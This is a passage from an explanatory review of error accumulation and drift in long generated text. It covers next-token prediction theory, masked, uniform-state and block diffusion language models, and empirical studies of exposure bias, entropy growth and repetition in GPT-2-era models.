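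The longer the answers, the worse B can be and still win:

| Tokens per answer | A's average loss (nats) | Highest rate of wrong answers on ordinary prompts at which B still wins | B's squared distance at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.35% | 0.0035 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 3.4% | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 29% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 97% | 1.6 |

A's squared distance is about 0.001 in every row.

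Length does cause this problem, but not through drift, because B makes its mistake on the first token, before it has generated anything that could mislead it. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a one-parameter model. Each token in its example is independent of the others, so exposure bias cannot arise, but a context that appears once in H sequences still pulls the parameter to a value that fits the common contexts badly. In these examples, length causes harm during training by giving rare texts a large weight in the choice of model.

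### The next-token prediction barrier

Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a different training method could do better. They compare methods by their approximation factor, which is roughly the learned model's squared distance divided by the best model's. In the example with answers of 1,000 tokens, log loss has a factor of about 210.

In principle, a method can keep this factor below a constant at every length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for an existing statistical technique called the ρ-estimator, which compares models in pairs. If x is the probability that one model gives to a whole training sequence, divided by the probability that its rival gives, the sequence counts against the first model by

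$$\tau(x) = \frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}}$$

This always lies between −1 and 1, so no single sequence can dominate. In the example, each ordinary prompt counts about 0.056 against B, while each rare prompt counts at most 1 against A. The rare prompts therefore contribute only 0.0005 on average, and A wins. However, the method has to find the strongest rival for every candidate model, which is computationally impractical for a large network.

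Practical training methods add up a separate loss for each token. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method of this kind has an approximation factor of at least order H, even with unlimited data, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. Ordinary log loss can have a factor much larger than H if a model gives some real tokens almost no probability, and they describe modifications that reduce the factor to roughly H.

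The barrier theorem is less worrying than its name suggests. Its proof uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer, and the best of those models has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$. At 1,000 tokens that is about $10^{-301}$, which is still negligible in practice when multiplied by 1,000. The construction behind models A and B is more worrying because users could notice the damage, but it applies to log loss and not to every token-by-token method.

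Getting far below the barrier is also computationally hard. Rohatgi and colleagues studied simple models that combine fixed features of the context with learned weights. They showed that if no fast algorithm can recover a certain kind of hidden rule from noisy data, as some cryptographers assume, then no efficient algorithm can keep the approximation factor constant for all such models, or even within certain bounds that grow more slowly than any power of H. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, learning the text in chunks of K tokens reduces the factor to about H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

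That left a wide gap between H and the factors they had ruled out. Jiang and colleagues closed much of it in November 2026, for the same simple models with two-token vocabularies. Their efficient algorithm reduces the influence of training sequences that would otherwise affect the model unusually strongly, and achieves a factor of order √H. At 1,000 tokens, that is about 32 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. They also prove, under a standard assumption closely related to P ≠ NP, that no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it must return a model from the original class. Neither result covers transformers, which learn their features as well as their weights.

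Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the barrier comes from the choice of Hellinger distance. They measure both the learned model and the best model by KL divergence over whole sequences, which is what log loss minimises. The approximation factor is then close to 1 at any length. The error from limited training data still grows in proportion to the length H, but a developer can reduce it by collecting more data.

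The theorem is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem in the example. B is the better model by KL divergence, so training returns the best model available and the factor is 1, but B still answers 20% of prompts incorrectly. KL divergence is a sensible measure for text compression, because log loss gives the length of the compressed file and B would produce shorter files. Xu and colleagues have shown that training meets its objective at every length, but that objective may not match the goal of a user who wants correct answers.

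### What would have to be true of real models

The optimistic result does not require a perfect model to exist. Foster and colleagues prove that log loss also avoids growth with length if the best available model is close to the truth in chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)}$$

This becomes enormous if the model gives almost no probability to something people write. Model A fails the test badly because it gives the right answer to a rare prompt a probability of $2^{-1000}$. The optimists' argument therefore requires that real models avoid such failures, even on very rare kinds of text, and that they have enough training text at the lengths people use. Foster and colleagues suspect that the decline others have observed in long generated text comes from difficulty learning the distribution, such as poor optimisation or an unsuitable architecture,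 rather than from next-token prediction itself.

For the results of Rohatgi and colleagues to support pessimism about real models, those models would have to predict some rare texts badly for token after token, and be able to improve on them only by getting worse at common ones. A larger network has more capacity to learn both, so this trade-off should weaken with scale. However, none of these four theoretical papers measures it in a large language model.

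Real models may be too far from human text for either result to apply. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which differs from human writing by a steady 0.02 nats per token, does so through many small differences. At 1,000 tokens, its squared Hellinger distance from human writing is about 1.99 out of a possible 2. That is too large for the optimistic bound to guarantee anything, and too large to be the small ε² that the other result multiplies by length. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their notion of misspecification is meaningful for training on internet text, and call for one that still works when the best model's error is large.

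Hundreds of slight preferences in wording that no reader would notice can add up to a squared distance of 1.99, so a distance this large doesn't mean that the writing is bad. Cao and Vempala's theorem is less demanding, because it only requires the model's text to pass tests of limited size.

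## The view that denoising a whole sequence avoids drift

Both sides of the argument so far assume that a model generates text from left to right, and disagree about how much damage its errors do. Supporters of diffusion would rather have the model denoise a whole sequence.

One complaint about autoregressive models is that their mistakes are permanent. In their October 2026 guide to building diffusion models, Kuleshov and colleagues also object that these models choose each token without knowing what will follow. A diffusion model drafts many positions at once and then revises them, so later words can influence earlier ones.

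In *Top 10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Diffusion Language Model*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) treat error accumulation as inherent to left-to-right generation, and compare diffusion to a sculptor who works on every part of a statue at once. They think the difference matters most in long research tasks, where new evidence may overturn an early hypothesis. A diffusion model could blank out and rewrite only the weak parts of a draft, while an autoregressive model would typically have to regenerate the text in order. In practice, an autoregressive model can also write a second draft or use an editing tool, but it can't change earlier words in a passage it's still writing.

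The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of a diffusion model revising an early error. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining an autoregressive model from its Gemma 4 family. The developers asked both models to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, did the calculation correctly, arrived at −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, then −15, and settled on −25 as the working developed later in the same passage. It needed five steps, and the finished text contained no wrong answer.

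This is an advantage when the answer has to come first. But Gemma 4's mistake didn't spread. All six lines of its working were right, and it detected the conflict. Both language models recovered in the two-state model's sense, but only Gemma 4 left the error in its output. The developers had also switched off the mode in which the models reason before answering, which would have let Gemma 4 do the working first.

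The report's figures suggest another argument, which is more directly about length. To write 256 tokens, an autoregressive model conditions on its own output 255 times. DiffusionGemma takes about 12 steps on average, so an error has fewer opportunities to lead to another. However, the model chooses many tokens in the same step and can't base any of those choices on the others.

The argument from revision depends on a model's ability to change a token it has already filled in, and the main kinds of diffusion differ in this ability.

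### Masked diffusion

To train a masked diffusion model, a program takes a human-written text, picks a masking rate m at random between 0 and 1, and blanks out each token with probability m. The model then predicts the missing tokens from whatever is still visible on either side. The loss for a text x, as Kuleshov and colleagues give it (with slightly different symbols), is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\text{blank in}\,z} -\log q(x_i \mid z)\right]$$

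where z is the text with its blanks. Dividing by m compensates for the number of blanks. At a masking rate of 0.25, only about a quarter of the tokens contribute to the sum, and dividing by 0.25 scales it back up to the full length. The result is an upper bound on the model's log loss for the whole text, so researchers can compare it with the log loss of an autoregressive model.

A two-word text shows what the formula measures. Write ℓ for the negative log-probability the model gives to a word. Both words A and B are blank with probability m², and A alone is blank with probability m(1 − m). Dividing by m and averaging over all masking rates gives

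$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(A) + \ell(B \mid A)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(B) + \ell(A \mid B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss of a model that writes A and then B, and the second is the loss of one that writes B and then A. For longer texts too, the masked diffusion loss is the ordinary log loss averaged over every possible order of writing. A masked diffusion model that fills in one blank at a time is therefore much like an autoregressive model, except that it can write in any order.

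To generate text, the sampler starts with a sequence of blanks. At each step, the model predicts a word for every blank, and the sampler commits some of these predictions, usually the most probable ones. The table below shows a six-word sentence generated in three steps, with two words committed at each step. The percentages are the probabilities the model assigns to its top guesses, and are invented for illustration.

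| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at step 1 | The (90%) | boat (30%) | ferry (50%) | leaves (40%) | at (45%) | nine (20%) |
| Text after step 1 | The | ___ | ferry | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| Guesses at step 2 | | last (40%) | | leaves (75%) | at (80%) | nine (25%) |
| Text after step 2 | The | ___ | ferry | leaves | at | ___ |
| Guesses at step 3 | | last (55%) | | | | nine (50%) |
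| Text after step 3 | The | last | ferry | leaves | at | nine |

At step 1, the leading guess for the second word is "boat", because the sentence might begin "The boat leaves". Once the third word is "ferry", "boat" no longer fits, and the guess changes to "last". An autoregressive model would have had to choose the second word after seeing only "The".

However, the model could drop "boat" only because the sampler hadn't committed it. If the sampler had committed both "boat" and "ferry" at step 1, every later step would have had to fit the remaining words around "The boat ferry". Kuleshov and colleagues say that standard masked diffusion cannot revise a token. Every visible word in the training examples is one that a person wrote, so the model isn't trained to replace a wrong one. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes a filled-in word as "locked in" even if the words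 around it change. The largest open masked models therefore add remasking or another correction method.

So the complaint that mistakes are permanent also applies to plain masked diffusion. Unlike an autoregressive model, masked diffusion can fill in tokens in any order. For example, it can write "The prime factors of N are…" by filling in the primes before N, although the sampler may not use that order.

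Filling in the easy words first could also limit the harm from mistakes. In the argument from imitation learning, a departure at step t of T can spoil at most T − t + 1 tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that limit averages about 500 if departures are equally likely at every step, but only about 50 if they all come in the last 100 steps. Leaving the most uncertain positions until last shifts the risk toward later steps. This doesn't help with confident mistakes, though, and an easy word can restrict a hard one, as when committing to "an" rules out "banana" as the next word.

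### Uniform-state diffusion

Uniform-state diffusion corrupts training text with random tokens instead of blanks. Each token has some probability t of being replaced by one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, so "The last ferry leaves at nine" might become "The last cactus leaves at seventeen". Nothing marks the replacements, and the model has to predict the original token at every position, including those that are already right. This trains it to treat any token in its input as possibly wrong.

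According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), a position in masked diffusion can only go from blank to filled, whereas in uniform-state diffusion every position holds a real token from the start and can be revised until the sampler commits it.

DiffusionGemma, for example, starts from 256 random tokens. At each step it calculates the probabilities of possible tokens at every position and draws one token for each. The sampler ranks the positions by entropy, from most to least certain. It accepts a token if the entropies of the positions ranked before it add up to no more than 0.1, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. If six positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4, the sampler accepts the first four, because the first three add up to 0.09, and randomises the last two. It stops when the most likely tokens are the same two steps running and the average entropy is no more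 than 0.005, or after 48 steps.

DiffusionGemma's sampler makes a new ranking at every step, so an accepted token can lose its acceptance on a later pass (*Blurring the Block Boundaries*, 2026). The model also receives a summary of its predictions from the previous step, which preserves information about close runners-up when the sampler picks a token.

Kuleshov and colleagues write that with this kind of diffusion, error correction "comes for free". That is true of errors that look like random words, but a model's own errors usually look plausible. Suppose that a draft says "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and that the rest of the text gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the author really wrote "Sydney". Call that chance π, and the size of the vocabulary V. The odds that "Sydney" is the original word and not a random replacement are

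$$\frac{(1-t)\,π}{(1-π)\,t/V}$$

DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so if t is 0.2, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that "Sydney" is the original token. A random draw almost never produces such a plausible word, so a model that had learned its training task perfectly would keep "Sydney". It would favour a replacement only if π were below about one in a million, as it might be for "The capital of Australia is cactus".

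This calculation describes an ideal model after basic training, and real models may behave differently. DiffusionGemma has a second training stage that rewards good answers in text the model itself generated, which could make it quicker to abandon plausible mistakes. Its sampler also rejects most uncertain tokens before they can cause errors in later steps. In the arithmetic example, −1 may have been a leading guess that the sampler never accepted, in which case a masked model could have dropped it too. Even so, a model that can revise any token may not identify which ones need revising.

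### Block diffusion

As described so far, both methods require the length of the text to be set in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that this wastes computation on short answers and may cut off long ones. Whole-sequence denoising also takes a lot of computation because any position can change at any step, so the model can't easily reuse its calculations for earlier text the way an autoregressive model can.

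Block diffusion solves both problems by dividing the text into blocks and writing them from left to right:

$$q(x) = \prod_{b=1}^{B} q\big(x^{(b)} \mid x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(b-1)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(b)}$ is block b, and the model produces each block by denoising. This is the ordinary autoregressive factorisation if each block is one token, and whole-sequence diffusion if a single block covers the whole text. Large models use block sizes in between. Kuleshov and colleagues list 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for a Chinese model called LLaDA and 256 for DiffusionGemma. LLaDA and Nemotron use masking within each block, and DiffusionGemma uses random tokens.

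| Method | What the model can see when it chooses a token | When the token becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | All earlier tokens | As soon as the model writes it |
| Masked diffusion, without remasking | Filled-in tokens on both sides | As soon as the sampler fills it in |
| Uniform-state diffusion | Every position, some of them holding random tokens | At the last step |
| Block diffusion with masking, without remasking | Earlier blocks, and filled-in tokens in its own block | As soon as the sampler fills it in |
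| Block diffusion with random tokens | Earlier blocks, and every position in its own block | When the block is finished |

Only uniform-state diffusion over a whole text lets the model revise every word until the end, and none of these three model families writes long texts that way. The DiffusionGemma report describes tokens in finished blocks as "permanently frozen". An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 40 blocks, so if "Sydney" is still there when the first block is finished, it stays in the text while the model writes the other 39. The model can still write "no, Canberra" in a later block, but an autoregressive model can do that too.

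The mismatch between training and generation also remains between blocks. In the first stage of its diffusion training, DiffusionGemma learns to denoise a block given uncorrupted earlier text, which is teacher forcing one block at a time. During generation, the model produces the earlier blocks itself. The second stage uses text that the model generated, which may narrow this gap.

In LeCun's formula, revision within blocks has the same effect as a lower error rate. If revision catches nine out of ten fatal errors before the block ends, answers can be about ten times longer with the same chance of being correct. The errors it misses are still permanent, so the chance of a correct answer still falls with length.

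### From translation to commercial models

Researchers first tried to generate text in parallel for speed. In 2018 Jiatao Gu and colleagues published a translation system that produced all the words of a sentence at once. A year later Marjan Ghazvininejad and colleagues introduced Mask-Predict, which filled in a whole translation, blanked out the words it had given the lowest probability and predicted them again. This let it revise words it had already chosen, which later plain masked diffusion models could not do.

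Researchers began applying diffusion to language in 2021. According to *Continuous diffusion language models*, part of the appeal was that diffusion seemed to fix theoretical flaws in autoregression, including exposure bias. In 2022 several groups tried continuous diffusion, which represents each token as a list of numbers and adds noise to those numbers. This work lost momentum in 2023, when one study found such a model 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. The essay speculates that ChatGPT's success had by then shifted researchers' attention from theoretical advantages to raw performance.

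Work on discrete tokens went better. In 2024, methods such as SEDD, which learns the ratios between the probabilities of different tokens, began to match small autoregressive models. Two larger masked models followed in 2025. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was trained from scratch, while Dream, with 7 billion, started from the weights of an existing autoregressive model. LLaDA models have since reached 100 billion parameters.

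Diffusion models are now in commercial use. The start-up Inception reported in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that dozens of companies had put its previous model, Mercury 2, into production. On October 19, 2026, it released Mercury 3, which Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* describes as more than 40 times the size of the original Mercury. Early customers use Mercury 3 for customer support, tutoring and web browsing. Google has published the weights of DiffusionGemma. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) introduced that model in June, in *DiffusionGemma*, as a way to generate text up to four times faster. But Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a discrete diffusion model with as much data and computing power as the leading autoregressive models.

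Speed is the main selling point of all these systems. Inception's announcement is mostly about Mercury 3's 1,068 tokens per second, its price and its benchmark scores, which are similar to those of rivals' small, fast models. The DiffusionGemma report calls low latency the principal advantage of text diffusion and self-correction an additional benefit. Commercial success is therefore weak evidence that diffusion avoids drift, since customers would have reason to buy a faster model even if it never corrected an error.

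### Drift in video

Drift is much easier to see in video. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to simulate the game *Doom* one frame at a time, based on the previous 64 frames and the player's key presses. In training, the previous frames came from the real game. When the model continued from its own frames, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, even with the player standing still. They fixed this by adding varying amounts of noise to the previous frames during training and giving the model the noise level, so that it learned to correct flaws in those frames. They then showed people three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play, next to clips of the real game. The viewers picked out the real game 50% of the time, no better than chance.

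The version that drifted used diffusion to produce every frame. Each frame corresponds roughly to a block in block diffusion, so the experiment shows that denoising within blocks does not by itself prevent drift from one block to the next.

Another remedy is to generate a few widely spaced frames, called anchors, across the whole video and then fill the gaps between them. Bendel, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Goodbye Drift* on 30-minute videos, measuring how much an image-quality score changed over stretches of about three minutes. With a model called LongLive, the average change was 5.94 points when it generated the video in order and 1.50 points with anchors. The method needs a fixed camera and, before it starts, a guide for every frame, such as the outlines of objects or the poses of people. Most writing tasks have no such guide. The nearest equivalent is an outline, which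 an autoregressive model can also write first. A bad anchor also spoils everything that depends on it, as a bad outline would.

More fundamentally, the comparison with text is loose because pixels vary continuously, while tokens are discrete. Each generated frame is slightly off, and the next frame inherits that error and adds its own. A language model's probabilities may also be slightly off at every step, but the sampler always outputs an exact token. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 97% when it should be 99%, the text will usually still contain "Canberra", and later steps will build on the correct word. The continuous text models of 2022 lacked this protection. According to the DiffusionGemma report, their denoising often moved into regions that matched no real word, and rounding to the nearest word then produced incoherent text.

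Training on noisy context is also harder to apply to text than to video. A little noise on a frame resembles the blur that builds up in generated video, but a random word doesn't resemble a plausible factual error. The style of a text may drift more as video does, because many small choices, each acceptable on its own, can gradually make a passage more repetitive or more unusual.

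## Does generated text measurably worsen as it gets longer?

Theory allows for anything from no drift to drift that ruins every long text, so researchers have tried to measure it. Three studies from the time of GPT-2 gave different answers. Braverman and colleagues found that models' predictions became much more uncertain as the text got longer, He and colleagues found that conditioning a model on its own text did almost no harm, and Arora and colleagues found that errors grew faster than the length of the text. These models are small by today's standards, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the reasons for the disagreement still matter because later studies use similar methods.

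### Uncertainty that grows as a model writes

Braverman and colleagues cut off passages of human text at random points and had a model continue them, sampling each word from the model's full probabilities without truncation. They generated more than 500 continuations, calculated the model's average entropy at each step, and used the value at step 700 to estimate where it would settle.

Entropy should stay close to log loss, but it rose well above that in all four models tested, two LSTMs (an older kind of network) and two transformers.

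| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Exponential of entropy at step 700 | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| Larger LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text and the largest rise, so predicting human text well did not guarantee steady writing.

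Part of GPT-2's rise in entropy may come from changes in the kind of text it was writing. OpenAI had not released the model's training or validation data, so Braverman and colleagues used several *New York Times* articles instead. Because GPT-2 had learned from all kinds of web pages, its continuation of a news article could turn into a forum thread or a list of products, making the next word harder to predict without the writing getting any worse. This explanation is less likely for the other three models, which continued text from the same collections they had trained on. Their entropy also rose, though by less.

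Braverman and colleagues also proved a worst-case bound. Let ε be the model's average divergence from human text per token, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. If L is the log loss and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy per step, then

$$|L - \bar{H}| \le \sqrt{2ε(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/ε)}{T}\right)$$

The bound applies after mixing a tiny share of random text into the model, so that no sequence has a probability of almost zero. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently two distributions can behave when the divergence between them is small. The divergence here is between whole sequences, so it grows with T. The term log M is the highest possible entropy, which a model reaches when it picks every word with equal probability.

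With an ε of 0.02, a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 68 nats. Entropy can't exceed 10.8 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing.

An example from the same paper shows why a low log loss can't give a much better guarantee. In it, a model writes exactly like a person, except that at each token it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. On human text, it gives each real word at least 99.9% of the correct probability, so the flaw adds only about 0.001 nats per token to its log loss. But by token 1,000, about 63% of its texts have turned into random words. If its log loss on human text is 3.2 nats, its average entropy at that point is about 8 nats, which corresponds to about 3,000 plausible next words instead of 24.

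This flaw barely raises the log loss because human text contains no long runs of random words, so training never tests what the model does after one. In terms of the two-state model, the flawed model has a recovery rate of zero. The bound therefore shows that a model with a low log loss could drift badly, but not that real models do.

Braverman and colleagues also reduced the drift in the first LSTM. For each candidate word, their method calculates how uncertain the model would be about the following word and adjusts the candidate's probability accordingly. They set the strength of the adjustment by minimising log loss on human text, so it does not sacrifice prediction to get steadier text. In long generated texts, the exponential of entropy fell by almost 20 points. At least some of the drift therefore came from a correctable flaw in the model and was not an unavoidable result of writing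 one token at a time.

### Swapping the model's context for a human one

High entropy on generated text is only indirect evidence that a model writes worse when it continues its own text. He et al. tested this by changing the context. They took the first 20 words of a Wikipedia article and added 20 to 60 more words, either from the real article or from the model. The model then wrote another 20 words. If a model writes worse when continuing its own text, those last 20 words should be worse when the added words came from the model than when they came from the article. If the effect builds up, the difference should grow as the context gets longer.

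They measured the difference with two ratios. The first, EB-M, scores the new text:

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score of the text written after a human context}}{\text{score of the text written after the model's own context}}$$

One of the scores is BLEU, which measures how many short phrases in the new text also occur in a set of human texts. EB-M does not check whether the new text fits what came before, so a second ratio, EB-C, looks at the next word in its context:

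$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's contexts}}\big[d(p,q)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{human contexts}}\big[d(p,q)\big]}$$

Here d is a distance between the true next-word distribution p and the model's distribution q. Both ratios are 1 if continuing from its own text doesn't make the model's predictions worse, and above 1 if it does.

Calculating EB-C requires the true distribution of the text, which nobody knows for human text. To get around this, He and colleagues treated a 16-layer transformer as the source of "human" text and trained a 4-layer transformer to imitate it. The smaller network was a poor imitation, with a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text compared with 24 for the larger one, so it had plenty of errors that could have built up.

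The table shows some of the results, along with those He and colleagues got when they shuffled the words of the human context. Here, EB-M uses BLEU, and EB-C uses a distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Words of context after the opening | EB-M, model's own context | EB-M, shuffled context | EB-C, model's own context | EB-C, shuffled context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.059 | 1.019 | 1.885 |
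| 40 | 1.003 | 1.082 | 1.013 | 1.869 |
| 60 | 1.001 | 1.102 | 1.011 | 1.886 |

Shuffled text clearly harmed the model, so the ratios can detect a bad context. The model's own writing did hardly any harm, and the harm did not clearly grow with length. Most of the other scores also stayed within 1% of 1.00. The final version of the study, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), added contexts of 100 words, and again most ratios hardly changed. The exception was backward-BLEU, a measure of variety, for which EB-M rose from 1.002 at 20 words to 1.010 at 100.

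Predictions got slightly worse with position whether the model or a human had written the context. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.104 after 20 words to 0.111 after 60 on the model's own text, and from 0.102 to 0.109 on human text. A researcher who measured only generated text would have wrongly attributed the increase to the model's own writing.

#### Self-recovery

He et al. then let the model write some text after a shuffled context before scoring its output. The damage from shuffling shrank as the model wrote more. By contrast, the model in Braverman et al.'s example never recovers after its first random word.

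In one test, the model continued a shuffled biography of Frank Headlam, an air force officer. Its first few words closed a stray bracket, and it then wrote a normal sentence about another officer taking over from Headlam in October 1942. This kind of recovery restores grammar and subject matter but not necessarily accuracy. In another continuation of the same biography, after 100 words of its own text, the model wrote that Headlam flew Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers" in the weeks after the war.

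He and colleagues also suggest why a model's own writing might do so little harm. EB-C is well above 1 only if a model often writes contexts that it handles badly. Suppose human texts begin with A or B equally often, while a model begins with A 90% of the time. If the model's error on the next letter is 0.4 after A and zero after B, its average error is 0.2 on human text and 0.36 on its own, which gives a ratio of 1.8. But a model that handles B better was probably trained on more texts that begin with B, so it should also write B more often. Training on log loss therefore tends to produce models that mostly write the kinds of text they handle best.

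This argument is reasonable for ordinary words and phrases but weaker for rare events. In a long text, a model has many chances to write something that it rarely or never saw in training, and it may continue poorly from there.

#### What human readers noticed

He and colleagues also asked 130 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to rate the 20-word continuations from 0 to 5. Each condition had 250 texts, and each text received five ratings. The raters scored quality before they saw the context, so that mistakes in the context would not affect the score, and then judged how well the continuation fitted the context.

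| Words of context after the opening | Quality after human context | Quality after model's context | Fit with human context | Fit with model's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

When the model continued its own writing, quality fell by about 1% and fit with the context by about 3%, with no sign that either drop grew. The drop in fit may be larger because it is harder for a continuation to fit a muddled context. However, the quality gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 points are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.08 points, so the ratings could rule out a rapid decline over 60 words but not a slow one.

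Neither ratio measures writing quality. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignores its context and picks words by their overall frequency would pass their tests easily, because no context could harm it. They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing. Most of its EB-C ratios were below 1, so it did better with its own text than with human text, but its developers had found that it wrote worse than ordinary models.

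### Counting the extra errors

Arora and colleagues tested where a real model falls between the bounds Tε and T²ε. They gave the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) 20,000 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles, and the model extended each to at most 512 tokens.

In place of the true distribution of human text, they used a version of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia, which they call an approximate oracle. The error at each token was the KL divergence between the predictions of the oracle and the model. If R(l) is the total error over the first l tokens of the model's own text, and ε is the average error per token on human text, then

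$$\text{excess error} = \frac{R(l) - l\,ε}{l\,ε}$$

The excess error is zero if the model does no worse on its own text than on human text. It was 39% under plain sampling and 61% under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Arora and colleagues report that the total error grew almost quadratically with length, and the excess almost linearly.

The percentages suggest much milder growth than the word "quadratically" does. At 512 tokens, the T²ε bound would allow an excess of about 51,000%, so the 39% excess under plain sampling puts the total error far closer to the lower bound than the upper one. If that excess grew steadily over the text, doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens multiplied the total error by about 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for purely quadratic growth. This is still drift in the strict sense, since the error per token would be about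 78% higher at token 512 than on human text.

Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity did not capture this increase. Log loss on human text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human contexts, but only 0.40 with the average error on contexts the model had generated.

The study's main weakness is its oracle, another GPT-2 that was also trained to predict the next token of human text. This training gives it no special information about how a person would continue a strange machine-written passage. In one of the paper's examples, greedy decoding got stuck repeating a sentence about a naval blockade. A person would stop, but a fine-tuned GPT-2 might well assign a high probability to another repeat. The two models' predictions would then match, and the measured error would be low even though the text was useless. In other odd contexts, their predictions might differ without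 either being right.

The oracle's extra training was on Wikipedia, while the tested model was trained on general web pages. As the generated text gets further from its 50-token opening, it may look less like an encyclopedia article, and the two models could disagree more for that reason alone. Some of the growth in their disagreement may therefore reflect a change of style rather than a build-up of errors.

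### Repetition and incoherence

Greedy decoding and plain sampling produce bad text in opposite ways. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used a GPT-2 with 762 million parameters to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. They measured each passage's perplexity under the same model and counted how many passages ended by repeating a phrase at least three times.

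The table compares their results with those of Arora and colleagues. Beam search, like greedy decoding, looks for highly probable text, but it tracks several possible continuations at once.

| | Perplexity of text (Holtzman) | Passages ending in a loop (Holtzman) | Repeated four-token phrases (Arora) | Excess error (Arora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% | 3% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 74% | 90% | 61% |
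| Beam search | 1.5 | 29% | 81% | 70% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% | 19% | 39% |

Greedy decoding produces text that is far too predictable. In Holtzman and colleagues' examples, a news story about stranded whales repeats the same statistic again and again. Plain sampling almost never loops, but its text is less predictable than human text and often makes little sense. One sampled continuation of the same story mentions a made-up species called the "umidauda".

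Repetition is the clearest case of a model's output reinforcing itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so once that token is the next one in the phrase, the model keeps repeating the phrase, and each repetition makes another more likely. Plain sampling gives the model a chance to leave this loop at every token.

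Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, so it would produce text unlike human writing even from a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads is the most likely result of every toss, but 1,000 heads in a row would look nothing like real tosses. Holtzman and colleagues similarly argue that people avoid saying the obvious, so human writing repeatedly uses words to which a model assigns fairly low probability.

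Training data may also contribute to repetition. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training text and in its output. Sometimes preventing the model from attending to repeated words during training greatly reduced the problem. This is compatible with the feedback-loop explanation, because a model that has learned to expect repetition would enter a loop more quickly. But it means that loops are not evidence of exposure bias alone.

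These opposite failures have opposite effects on entropy, which is higher when text is less predictable. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Mirostat* by measuring predictability at each position in generated text. They used the smallest GPT-2 to generate ten passages of 900 tokens from the same opening. When they allowed only a few likely words at each step, the text became more predictable and more repetitive as it went on. When they allowed nearly all words, it became less predictable and less coherent. Ten passages from one opening are a small sample, but the rise in entropy under loose settings fits what Braverman and colleagues had found.

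Measuring only entropy could therefore make a loop look like an improvement, and measuring only repetition could miss incoherence. Arora and colleagues' quality measures all concern repetition or the range of words used. Their lowest excess error, 25%, came from sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words even more common than plain sampling does. A form of top-p, which removes unlikely words, had an excess error of 49%, worse than plain sampling. Holtzman and colleagues combined human ratings with a statistical measure and found the reverse, with top-p scoring 0.97 and plain sampling 0.67. The models and settings differed, but the results still suggest that a low excess error is not a reliable sign of good writing.

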